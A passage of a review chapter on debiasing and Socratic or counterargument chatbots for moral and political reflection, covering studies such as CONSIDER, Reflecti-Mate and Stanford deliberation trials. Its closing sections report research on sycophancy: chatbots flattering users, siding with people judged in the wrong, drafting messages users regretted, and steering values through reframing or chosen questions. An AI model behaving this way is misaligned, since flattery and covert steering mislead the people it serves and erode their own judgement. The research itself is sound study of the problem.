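Better understanding needs its own measure. Fernbach and colleagues recorded how well people thought they understood a policy, not how well they actually understood it. After his conversation with the assistant, the man might read up on enforcement, conclude that the law would fail without free buses, and campaign for both. He would then understand the policy better and hold a stronger position than when he started. To check whether he had learned anything, the assistant could ask him what the law would do in a village that has no bus, much as Rozenblit and Keil tested people's understanding of a cylinder lock by asking how to pick one.

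## Asking people to consider the opposite view

Suppose the man who wants road tests for drivers over 80 finds a study in which crashes fell after one region introduced them. He will probably take it as confirmation. If the study had found no fall in crashes, he might have asked how many drivers it covered and whether the winter was unusually icy. A consider-the-opposite prompt asks him to imagine that the evidence had favoured the other side, which is meant to get him to ask those questions of the study he liked too, since they apply just as well to it.

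### The capital punishment studies

The best-known test of this idea reused a 1979 procedure in which Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies of whether it deters murder. One seemed to show that it does and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing, in its methods as well as its results. By their own reports, the two sides ended up further apart after reading the same evidence. Later survey experiments with much larger samples have mostly found that people move slightly towards the evidence they read, so this polarisation may be less common than it once seemed. Judging evidence you agree with more leniently is a separate bias, and the man with the crash study could have it without his views becoming more extreme.

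Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran the procedure again with two kinds of instructions, both quoted in Stafford's *How to overcome bias* (2017). One told participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to weigh the evidence like a fair judge or juror. The other told them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study as highly, or as poorly, "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side of the issue".

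The people told to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment. Those told to consider the opposite didn't rate the study they agreed with as the better one, and their views didn't become more extreme.

A second experiment tested the idea on first impressions. Someone who suspects that a stranger is outgoing may ask what she does to liven up a party, and almost any answer will make her sound outgoing. Here too, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair. Across the two experiments, which had 150 participants, Lord and colleagues either told people directly to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice.

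### Why a wish to be fair did not help

Stafford gives two possible explanations of the original bias. People may believe what they want to believe and so need a better motive, or they may want the truth but fail to imagine how things could be otherwise, and so need a better method. He thinks the results support the second explanation.

Telling people to be fair doesn't show them where they are being unfair. Someone who finds flaws in an unwelcome study feels that she is being rigorous, and the flaws may be real, but she can't see that she would have overlooked them in a study she liked. Asking her to consider the opposite lets her see this. She imagines the same study with the opposite result, and if her opinion of the method changes, the result must have influenced it.

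The instruction to be fair stated much more openly what the experimenters wanted, yet it had less effect, which is evidence against the idea that participants were just trying to please them. The results don't rule out other motives. A person may fail to imagine the opposite because she doesn't want to, and a direct instruction could overcome that reluctance as well as a lack of imagination.

The method also suits factual questions better than questions of value. Participants judged evidence about whether capital punishment deters crime, but someone can oppose it either way. The daughter deciding about the care home could use the instruction almost word for word on a study of falls in care homes. The instruction is harder to apply to her promise to her father, because a promise has no result to reverse. The assistant would have to ask her to imagine something else, such as that her brother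 had made the promise and wanted to break it.

Considering the opposite has also reduced bias in other kinds of judgement. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls people's own estimates towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. A second study found that the effects of the number and the arguments were additive, which suggests that the arguments offset the number's pull without removing it. These studies support the general strategy, but they don't repeat the capital punishment experiment.

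### When the opposite is hard to think of

An assistant may do worse by asking for ten reasons for the other side than by asking for one or two. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found this pattern in a study of hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was likely all along. Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won.

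In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, those who didn't know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning, on average. Those who knew the outcome estimated what they would have said without knowing it, and gave the actual winner 58%. Students who first listed two alternatives to the actual outcome gave 54%, which was not reliably lower, while those asked for ten gave 68%. The students asked for ten listed about nine on average and rated the task much harder than those asked for two. Sanna and colleagues think they took the difficulty as a sign that the losing side had few ways to win.

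*Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports a similar result for a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve alternatives increased hindsight bias, unless people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge.

There is reason to doubt this explanation. It depends on the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge how many examples exist by how easily they come to mind. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychology, describes two failed attempts to repeat the original experiment, one with 1,323 people. A 2018 meta-analysis found a moderate effect even after correcting for unpublished failures, but the post argues that the correction was inadequate and estimates that the typical effect is close to zero. It also notes that Sanna retracted eight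 articles under suspicion of fraud, including one with ease-of-retrieval results, and it gives little weight to his other strong results on the effect.

The post allows that the effect may be real where people know little about a subject, such as which side was likely to win a forgotten war. It may not apply to someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years. Even so, a designer loses little by asking for one or two opposing reasons instead of ten, since a long list would be tedious and the later items would probably be weak.

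If the daughter can't think of any reason for her father to stay at home, the assistant could tell her that she just hasn't thought about it enough. That might keep the question from backfiring, but it might also be untrue. Sometimes people struggle to find arguments for the other side because there are few good ones.

### An opponent on request

An assistant can also supply the opposing view itself. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a web-based prototype from the University of Oxford. They built it for disputes such as abortion, immigration and war, in which people's positions are part of their identity and many avoid the subject because of the possible social consequences.

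The design draws on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which gives three reasons for engaging with views one rejects, none of which depends on the two sides agreeing. The other view may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. And if it is entirely wrong, answering it helps people understand their own position, which otherwise becomes "dead dogma" that they hold out of habit.

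CONSIDER takes the user through five stages. Suppose a woman picks immigration from the list of topics. The system asks her to narrow it to a specific question, and she chooses whether the government should house asylum seekers in a closed hotel in her town. In the second stage, it asks what she believes, why, and how strongly. She is firmly against the plan because nobody consulted the town. The system writes a summary of her position, which she can correct before she confirms it.

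She doesn't take part in the third stage, in which a separate AI agent (a language model with its own instructions) uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees with her. The profile lists this person's core values, the commitments they won't give up, the claims they would make and their main reason for rejecting her view. In her case, this person might believe that a town has no right to refuse shelter to people who have nowhere else to go.

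In the fourth stage, the argument, another agent speaks for the opponent, working from the finished profile. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues separated the two tasks because language models tend to agree with users and copy their wording. An agent that made up its position as it went along might gradually give way, or say the reverse of whatever she said. The agent is supposed to give reasons that follow from the profile, ask about anything unclear and find out where the disagreement lies. For example, whether the local surgery is already full is a factual question, but if she would still object after the government had paid for two more doctors, the dispute is about who gets to decide.

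Finally, other models analyse the transcript. They show her where she and the opponent agreed and disagreed, and which points they never discussed but might have agreed on. They report which moral concerns, such as fairness or harm, came up most. They also assess her "epistemic humility", meaning how far she admitted uncertainty and took the counterarguments seriously. This last assessment doesn't suit the rest of the design well, because a user who has thought hard about the question and is rightly sure of her answer could look less humble than one who gives in.

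CONSIDER doesn't aim for agreement because several coherent sets of values support opposing answers in these disputes, and there may be no principled position halfway between them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also reject moderation as a measure of success. They want the user to come away with a clearer idea of what she values and where her values conflict with someone else's.

The paper lists seven risks, based on a seminar in February 2026 at which sixteen experts tested the prototype. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people. They might let it form their moral beliefs for them, a risk that is greatest when it summarises their position in its own words. The opponents might represent only a narrow range of moral views, and the tool might encourage people to treat a social problem as a technical one. Being challenged might entrench users' views, or they might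 treat the conversation as a contest to be won. Some might find the conversation distressing, especially if they already have mental health problems.

CONSIDER can't search for evidence, so it may repeat stock arguments or fail to correct a user's false claim. It also assumes that open debate between individuals is a good way to handle disagreement, which not every community accepts. No one has yet reported a trial of whether it clarifies anyone's values, so the case for it rests on Mill's argument and the logic of its design. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call such a trial the most immediate next step.

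### Counterarguments to trolley judgements

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, studied what happens when people simply receive an opposing case from a language model. They tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants judged whether it was appropriate, in the two trolley dilemmas, to divert the trolley with a switch and to push a man off the footbridge. Each then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged the case again. The researchers had generated the arguments beforehand, so everyone who gave the same answer to a case saw the same text.

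About 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. Among older adults the figures were 39% and 41%, compared with 23% and 32% among younger ones. This age difference in reversals was not statistically significant, but older adults moved significantly further along the six-point scale in the switch case. In the footbridge case, the older adults who reversed scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who didn't.

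People who found a judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it in both cases, and those with little confidence in their first answer were more likely to reverse it in the switch case. Neither general trust in AI nor previous use of a language model made a detectable difference. The finding about previous use is uncertain for older adults, since only nine of the 74 had used one.

No participants received the same arguments from a person, so the study can't show that the language model had any special influence. It also had no group that judged the cases twice without seeing a counterargument, and some people would probably have changed their minds anyway about a case they found difficult. The setting may have added pressure, since an experimenter reminded participants of their first answer and then had them read aloud an argument that it was wrong. They learned only afterwards that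 ChatGPT had generated an argument against each possible answer, so the one they read was not an evaluation of theirs.

But a real conversation might have persuaded more people than a video did. Tamura and colleagues warn against treating the reversals as harm, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer. For the same reason, the reversals can't count as improvements.

### Making the opposite case or receiving it

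None of these studies directly compares people who construct the opposing case with people who are given one. The closest evidence comes from Lord and colleagues, who reduced bias both by instructing people to consider the opposite view and by giving them materials that made another possibility easier to see. However, those materials did not contain a finished argument.

Writing the opposing case oneself takes more effort than reading one, and the result is often worse. A daughter who is asked why her father might be right to stay at home could write that he is stubborn and hates change. An assistant could suggest a reason he might give himself, such as that he would rather fall in his own kitchen than be safe in a place where he knows nobody. That would be a guess, but she could check it by asking him.

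A person can judge an argument more easily when she has made it herself, because she knows where each part came from and which parts she finds weak. She also can't mistake it for an expert's verdict. If she is instead given a fluent argument when she is already unsure, she may accept it because she can't think of a reply. The people who wavered most in the trolley study were in a similar position, and people like them are also the most likely to ask an assistant for help.

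Prompts to consider the opposite view differ in how close they come to advocacy. The original instruction gave people a way to check their own arguments without supplying any. An assistant comes closer to advocacy when it mentions a consideration the user has missed, and closer still when it argues the whole case and answers her objections, as CONSIDER's opponent does. CONSIDER at least makes it clear that its opponent argues for the other side, unlike a chatbot with a hidden aim. The clearest sign of advocacy is that an assistant chooses its next argument based on what has moved the user so far, because it is then trying to steer her conclusion instead of helping her examine it.

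Giving every user the opposing case doesn't make an assistant even-handed. If a language model argues better for moving parents into care than for leaving them at home, it will change more minds in that direction, even if it always argues against the user's starting view. A designer could measure this by giving the assistant to users who start from each position and comparing how many switch. If a daughter wants to move her father into care and he wants to stay at home, the assistant could first ask her to make the best case for letting him stay, and offer its own only if she gets stuck. Before she reads the assistant's argument, it should tell her that it would have argued for the care home if she had agreed with her father.

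## Trials of Socratic chatbots

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on AI that asks instead of telling, using problems with right answers. In it, 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically sound. Some got no help, some read an AI system's explanation of whether the reasoning held, and others got the same information as a question, so they had to decide for themselves whether the conclusion followed. Those who got questions were the best at spotting flawed statements, even though the explanations were always correct.

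This gave designers some reason to prefer questions. But when the daughter decides about the care home, neither she nor an experimenter can look up the right answer. Later trials have dealt with political opinions and personal decisions, where researchers must decide how to measure success before they can say whether a chatbot helped.

### The Stanford experiments

Enríquez, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, tested a Socratic chatbot on political questions in two experiments with 5,000 participants. He released the results in October 2025 as a working paper, *Beyond argumentation*. Both experiments ran on deliberation.io, a platform built for research on public debate.

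The first trial was about gun regulation and mental illness. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley and colleagues, 2025) is the registered plan for a trial with the same platform, topic and main conditions, and it describes what each group does. In the Socratic condition, a language model asks open questions about the participant's argument and gives no opinions. A second group writes four or five sentences supporting their view, without any AI. In a third group, a language model asks people how they feel about the issue and helps them manage those feelings, for instance by taking a neutral perspective. In a fourth, it only corrects their grammar and suggests clearer phrasing, to test whether using an AI is enough by itself to change people's views.

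The conversations were probably short, with room for only a few questions. The plan also includes a group that waits two minutes, which Braley and colleagues give as the average time for the paragraph or the Socratic dialogue. For example, a man might write that nobody with a psychiatric diagnosis should own a gun. The chatbot asks why, and he says such people are dangerous. When it asks which diagnoses he has in mind, he thinks of his cousin, who has taken lithium for twenty years and goes duck hunting every November, and he hesitates, even though the chatbot hasn't told him anything new.

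Enríquez found that the Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing, a conversation about feelings, or grammar correction did. The comparison with writing is the most informative, because both groups had to support their own view but only one had to answer questions about it. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, partly by chance, but this should happen equally in every group and so should not explain the difference between them.

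The second experiment compared the Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. People with extreme positions again moderated them. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect on positions was largest for abortion, the issue on which the two parties had agreed most beforehand. Because this experiment had no writing group, it can't show that the chatbot's questions raised donations more than a few minutes of thinking alone would have.

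Braley and colleagues calculated that 1,500 people would let them reliably detect a difference of about 6 to 10 percentage points in the share who compromised. Their plan gives 6 February 2025 as the start of the intervention and 26 February as the date of registration. If this is the plan for Enríquez's first experiment, some data may have come in before he and his colleagues registered it, which would weaken the protection registration is supposed to give.

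After a month, only some of the changes had lasted. Participants' views on issues they had not discussed with the chatbot barely changed. Lara hoped that SocrAI would teach people to reason, a general skill that ought to carry over to other topics. These conversations seem to have changed people's views on one issue without much improving their reasoning.

### Why asking for reasons might moderate people

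The Stanford result is surprising because giving reasons for a view left it unchanged in Fernbach and colleagues' experiment and strengthened it in Crawford and Ruscio's. Yet Enríquez's chatbot asked people to argue for their own side, and those with extreme views moved towards the middle.

His analysis of the transcripts offers a possible explanation. People in the Socratic condition considered more alternative perspectives, but their arguments did not improve. A follow-up question can remind people of someone, such as a cousin, whom they would not think of when writing on their own. Many theorists of deliberation expect discussion to change minds by exposing people to better reasons or making them produce some. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) suggests that epistemic humility may matter more than better arguments.

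This explanation is plausible but not established. Enríquez randomly assigned people to conditions, but he couldn't randomly assign how many perspectives they considered. Some people might have mentioned the other side more often because their views were already softening. Perspectives are also hard to count. Braley and colleagues planned to measure the diversity of perspectives partly by how varied a participant's vocabulary was and how much the meanings in the text varied. A participant who wandered off the subject would score high on both measures.

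The effect was concentrated among people who were unsure of their views at the start, readily took cues from political elites, and had little contact with the other party. Perhaps they had borrowed their opinions and could offer little support when the chatbot asked for it, which is what Socrates' questions were meant to reveal. But people who readily take cues from politicians may also take them from a chatbot, and infer from its repeated questions that something is wrong with their position. Less confident people were also more likely to reverse their answers in one of Tamura and colleagues' trolley dilemmas, where they had read an outright counterargument. Low confidence therefore doesn't show whether someone who changed their mind was thinking or deferring.

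Participants reported as much agency after the Socratic dialogue as in the other conditions, which Enríquez and colleagues take as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. The ratings are good evidence that people didn't feel pushed, but they wouldn't reveal steering that people hadn't noticed. Enríquez and colleagues also describe experiments with two equally slanted chatbots, in which people judged the one that validated their views to be unbiased and the one that disagreed to be biased. The validating chatbot made people more extreme and more certain.

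### Chatbots that argue as well as ask

Other trials have compared questioning with open argument. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat about one of four polarised topics, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One chatbot argued against the participant firmly and directly. Another also argued, but was more accepting of different views and asked questions. A third talked about something unrelated to politics. People who received counterarguments had less extreme views afterwards than those who had the unrelated chat. Those who talked to the accepting, questioning version also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them and were more willing to recognise limits in their own knowledge.

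The questions may therefore have affected how people regarded their opponents more than they affected people's own positions. But this chatbot was also more accepting than the blunt one, and its acceptance alone might have made people warmer toward their opponents.

Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested several theories of political persuasion with language models. One of the chatbots asked reflective questions instead of debating, according to Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026). The approaches shifted views by similar amounts, and neither tailored messages nor extended conversation clearly outperformed a single basic argument. Questioning may be unnecessarily slow for a designer who only wants to moderate opinions.

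These experiments are about policies, and none compares a questioning chatbot with an advising one on a moral choice in the participant's own life. Researchers could recruit people who are deciding on care for a parent and have a language model interview all of them about their values. The model would then spend the same amount of time with each person, recommending an option to half of them and questioning the other half. A month later, researchers could ask everyone what they had decided, why, and whether they would decide the same way again.

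### A life decision, a complaint and an unhelpful belief

Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, did study people facing a major life decision. Their agent, developed mainly at Delft University of Technology, looks for what someone has neglected. The person first writes down their thoughts without help. A language model then sorts these into three main categories. Internal thoughts are about feelings or personal values, external ones about facts, circumstances or other people, and experiential ones about the past. For each category, the software calculates two figures:

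focus = the sum, over all thoughts in the category, of (1 + the number of elaborations)

average depth = focus ÷ the number of thoughts

An elaboration is a reason or detail that the person adds to a thought. Suppose the daughter writes three external thoughts. She mentions her father's falls and adds two details, mentions a vacancy at the care home and adds one detail, and says without elaborating that her brother lives four hours away. The external category then has a focus of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and an average depth of 6 / 3 = 2. She also writes that she feels guilty but doesn't say why, so the internal category scores 1 for both focus and depth. She writes nothing about past experience, so that category scores 0.

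At each turn, with probability ε, the agent explores by asking a prepared question from a neglected category, such as how she made a hard decision before. Otherwise it follows up on an undeveloped thought, perhaps by asking what the guilt is about. Either way, it then updates the figures. If she says she left something out deliberately, the agent is supposed to respect that.

Half of the study's 128 participants talked to this agent, and the other half talked to one with the same language model and general aims but no running profile of their thoughts. People using the profiling agent used more language that combined reasoning, emotion and intuition, and participants thought it was better at helping them consider a decision from all sides. People using the simpler agent all talked in similar ways, mostly in analytical terms. A chatbot with only general instructions to encourage reflection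 may therefore lead people with different habits of thought to talk about their decisions in much the same way.

The language measure is partly circular, however. Tarvirdians and colleagues counted past-tense verbs and words for seeing, hearing and feeling as signs of intuition, but an agent that asks about past experience will get more past-tense verbs whether or not participants have integrated anything. Participants also made no decision during the study, so it can't show whether the agent leads to better choices. The software also puts feelings and values in one category, so it would classify the daughter's fear of another fall and her belief that promises must be kept as the same kind of thought, even though telling them apart is a large part of examining one's values.

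Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026) tested PerspectiveCoach, a chatbot that asks people to understand someone else's concern, with 18 software developers, nine men and nine women. Each imagined working for a large social media platform and read a real user's post about the sexualisation and harassment of Muslim women online during Eid in 2021. Over five rounds, the chatbot asked them to restate the user's concern in their own words. It was supposed to object if they copied the post or added blame that wasn't in it. The exercise took about 45 minutes.

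The restatements came closer to the original in both wording and meaning over successive attempts. But all the developers used the chatbot, so practice alone could explain the improvement. In a separate study of people talking to each other, the restatements were more faithful from the start. Some developers reported greater self-awareness, and they rated the tool highly. Still, someone could restate the complaint perfectly and remain convinced that a platform has no duty to act on it. The exercise would have helped him understand the complaint more fairly, but it would not have tested his reasons for rejecting it.

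Socrates 2.0 is a chatbot that asks people questions about beliefs that make them unhappy, as a therapist does in cognitive behavioural therapy. A therapist might ask a patient who thinks that all his colleagues despise him what evidence he has for and against this. In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025) let 61 adults use the chatbot as they liked for four weeks. On average they used it about seven times, for ten exchanges at a time. Their symptoms of depression, social anxiety, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder fell by 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations, a small improvement.

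There was no comparison group, so some participants might have improved anyway, and average initial scores were often below the clinical range. Some users disliked the repeated questions, although Held and colleagues had tried to prevent repetition by adding two hidden AI agents. One advises the chatbot on its questioning, and the other estimates whether the user's belief is changing so that the chatbot can adjust.

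The second hidden agent makes sense in therapy, where a patient may want to weaken a false and painful belief. In a conversation about values, the same mechanism would steer the person. If the chatbot treated the daughter's belief that she must keep her promise as the thing to change, and altered its questions until the belief weakened, it would have decided the question for her before she began. The improvement in symptoms is therefore not evidence that such a tool helps people examine their values better.

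### What counts as successful reflection

A change in someone's rating doesn't show why it changed. Suppose the man who wants road tests for drivers over 80 rates his support for the law at 7 out of 7 before talking to a chatbot and at 4 afterwards. He may have realised that he doesn't know whether the tests would save lives. Or he may have been tired and picked the middle to end the conversation, or guessed that the chatbot disapproved and been too polite to insist on his view.

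Experimenters can partly separate these explanations. They could estimate how much of the change in ratings comes from fatigue by including a control group that spends the same time on an equally tedious task. Asking for the second rating in an apparently unrelated survey would reduce the pressure to please. Enríquez's donation measure also helps, because someone who only wants to finish has little reason to give money to the other side. It is less useful for ruling out deference, since a person who has accepted the chatbot's implied verdict might donate sincerely.

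Even if the man did reconsider, it is unclear why an answer of 4 should be better than a 7. For this reason, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues don't judge CONSIDER by whether it moderates people's views. On a measure of moderation, someone who went from firmly opposing the torture of prisoners to being undecided would count as a success, while someone who started undecided and thought her way to firm opposition would count as a failure. A chatbot instructed to talk everyone into answering 4 would get the best possible score. The midpoint also depends on which policy the researcher chose to ask about.

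The case for moderation is stronger in politics than in private decisions, because citizens have to live under common laws and can compromise more easily when fewer of them hold extreme positions. This argument values moderation for its effect on public life, whether or not the moderate view is right, and researchers can measure that effect more directly. Argyle and colleagues found that messages which moderated some people's attitudes had weaker and less consistent effects on their willingness to treat opponents as fellow citizens with a right to be heard. If the goal is tolerance, Hruschka and Appel's warmth ratings are a closer measure of it than a policy scale.

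People can also change their views without society becoming less divided. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports that conversations with six language models moved people's average views in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens learn about an issue and then discuss it. But the conversations did not narrow the gap between the parties or reduce the overall spread of opinion.

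Measuring consistency avoids the bias towards the middle, because a firm view can be as coherent as a mild one. The Deliberative Reason Index, which Enríquez and colleagues recommend building on, applies this idea to groups. It compares how far people agree about the considerations behind an issue with how far they agree about what to do. A group scores well if people who share reasons tend to share conclusions, even if the group remains deeply split. But Huck Finn could have become consistent by turning in Jim, so a higher score doesn't mean anyone has kept the right commitments. The daughter would also score lower on consistency for leaving a hard conflict open when she has good reason to.

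Stability is a useful check because a change that lasts a month is unlikely to be mere fatigue, but it doesn't distinguish reflection from persuasion. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, a chatbot argued for policies such as legal markets in kidneys. All four of its styles of argument shifted people's attitudes, and most of the changes remained a week later. Someone who keeps thinking after a Socratic conversation, meanwhile, may change her mind again, which would lower her stability score. Stability is a somewhat better measure of changes in people's attitudes towards their own beliefs. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Baten and Mahjabin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 400 people in which reflective conversations with an AI raised intellectual humility, the recognition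 that one's beliefs may be wrong. The gain was still present after two weeks, and people can become humbler in this sense without changing their view on any particular issue.

To test for later endorsement, researchers ask the person to judge the change. After a month, the man could reread his conversation, see what the chatbot would have asked if he had opposed the law, and say whether he still accepts his conclusion and the way he reached it. This respects the user's final word and gives him a chance to recognise that he was tired or eager to please. The test is fallible because people tend to defend decisions they have already made, and someone thoroughly persuaded by a chatbot will probably endorse the result. Researchers should therefore ask the same questions of people who kept their original view. If nearly everyone in both groups approves, their approval is little evidence of how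 well anyone thought.

There is little evidence that Socratic chatbots improve reasoning skill, the outcome closest to what Lara and Deckers hoped for. Enríquez found no improvement in arguments. Degen (2026) studied students learning to formulate research questions and found that Socratic guidance from an AI increased the reflection they reported, but their questions were not detectably better or worse than the other group's. Self-reports of deeper thinking may therefore overstate any gain in skill. After learning what Socrates 2.0 would ask, one user told Held and colleagues, "I don't even feel like I need to go on the app." To test whether people in general learn to question themselves, researchers would have to take the chatbot away, give them an unfamiliar dilemma and see what questions they ask themselves.

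## What general-purpose chatbots do with questions of value

Most people who talk to an AI about their values use a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, often the same one they use for emails and recipes. For example, a woman might tell hers that her father has fallen again, that a care home has a free room, and that her brother accuses her of getting rid of their father. She then asks whether she is being selfish. Nobody has told the chatbot to ask her questions, so its reply depends on how its developer trained it and how she describes the situation.

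*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed how people describe their conversations with chatbots in Reddit communities about AI, mental health and religion. People valued being able to talk anonymously at any time, without feeling judged or owing anything in return. Some rehearsed difficult conversations with chatbots or used them to reflect on their beliefs, including religious ones. The paper also warns that chatbots could replace existing moral or spiritual authorities. Because people who post about their chatbots on Reddit may not be typical, the study shows that these uses exist but not how common they are.

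### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested moral and political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own opinions on them. The company also wants Claude to support people's ability to think for themselves, and to avoid flattering them or fostering reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

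OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version says a model should not flatter users or steer them towards its own agenda. Where people reasonably disagree about a moral question, the model should explain the relevant norms and perspectives without taking a side, but it should say plainly that something like slavery is wrong.

Neither document requires a model to answer moral questions by asking questions. An assistant could comply by fairly summarizing what different people think children owe their parents, and the daughter might learn nothing about her own view. The documents also describe aims, which training may not achieve. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers generate some training data from documents like these but still rely heavily on human feedback, which can reward agreement over accuracy.

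### How Claude responds to users' values

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took 700,000 of Claude's conversations with users from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for interpretation more than facts. A language model then labelled how Claude had responded to any values the user expressed.

Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of these conversations, acknowledged them neutrally in 10%, reframed them in 7% and resisted them in 5%. In most of the others, the user expressed no clear values, so Claude supported users' values in about two-thirds of the conversations where they came up. Many of the conversations had little to do with moral choices, so this figure makes Claude seem more compliant than it was. Users expressed "authenticity" more often than any other value, mostly in requests for marketing content, fiction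 and career materials. When Claude strongly resisted a user's values, the user usually wanted harmful or unethical content.

Reframing, in which Claude acknowledges a concern but suggests another way to see it, was disproportionately common in conversations about mental health and relationships. It is also the response most likely to affect someone like the daughter. If she said that a good daughter keeps her promises, Claude might reply that looking after herself is part of looking after her father. That could help her, but it would also introduce a value she hadn't mentioned.

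An assistant can introduce values without naming them. If someone complains that their job doesn't suit them, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role favours personal agency, while one that suggests using the job to learn new skills favours professional growth. Claude was unusually likely to express the value "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice. Many people find this idea useful, but it is a particular view of what family members owe one another, which the daughter's father might not share.

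The models in the study, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Claude models also did the labelling, although human reviewers checked a sample. In a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang, Durmus and colleagues leave open whether this was appropriate or whether Claude was agreeing with people to please them.

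### When users hand over the judgement

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm more directly, examining 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 to see whether the assistant might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They define a value judgement as distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values. Transcripts rarely show what those values are, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion, which arises when users delegate moral judgements to the AI. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

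The grading instructions are meant to separate distortion from helping people clarify their values. In one example graded "none", a user spends ten messages asking what a good person would do about a friend in an abusive relationship. The AI asks what worries the user and what they have considered, and the user reaches their own conclusion. Telling someone once that it was disrespectful to stop replying after three dates is graded mild. Telling someone with great confidence that their parents are right and they should study engineering instead of art is graded moderate, even if only done once, because so much depends on the choice. The severe examples include a user who consults the AI about divorce, parenting and politics and trusts its judgement above their own.

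These rules have two gaps. First, they don't count agreement with a judgement the user has already made. If the man with the dangerous neighbour calls the neighbour a selfish old fool and Claude agrees, the grader should treat this as the man's own judgement. The grader should count the response only if Claude goes further and confidently judges the neighbour itself. Second, the rules treat clarifying questions as safe, so a grader could miss an assistant that used its choice of questions to steer people.

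Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. The overall rate is low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software development. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion. Where value judgements were at risk, users typically asked Claude to judge someone in their lives. Claude might call a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and say the user deserved better, and users seldom pushed back.

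Sharma and colleagues found no actual cases of distorted value judgements in this sample. But they could detect a case only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret, so they would miss people who had adopted the AI's verdict as their own. They did find actual distortion of actions in 0.018% of conversations. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

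In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, but the share was much smaller when there were signs that a value judgement or action had actually been distorted. People may like being given a verdict and only become unhappy with it when they regret acting on it. But the ratings don't show what users would have thought of a different reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

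This matters for the companies' rules because ratings can feed into training through a preference model, which predicts which replies people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations in which the user invited the AI to take over. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how often answers were disempowering. A company that wants its chatbot to protect people's independent thinking will therefore probably have to reward that specifically.

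### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, which removes their reason to think again. If the assistant tells the daughter that she is a caring person who must do what is right for her, it gives her no conflict to resolve and no opposing view to answer. She becomes more confident without having learned anything, and she may count the reply as an outside opinion when it mostly repeats her own account.

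A sycophantic reply can even contradict the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of someone who says "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". When they tested 11 language models on questions from people seeking advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In an exchange quoted by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply pointed out that visitors were meant to take it home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The gap between the models' judgments and people's is large, although Reddit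 verdicts aren't the moral truth and GPT-4o is an old model.

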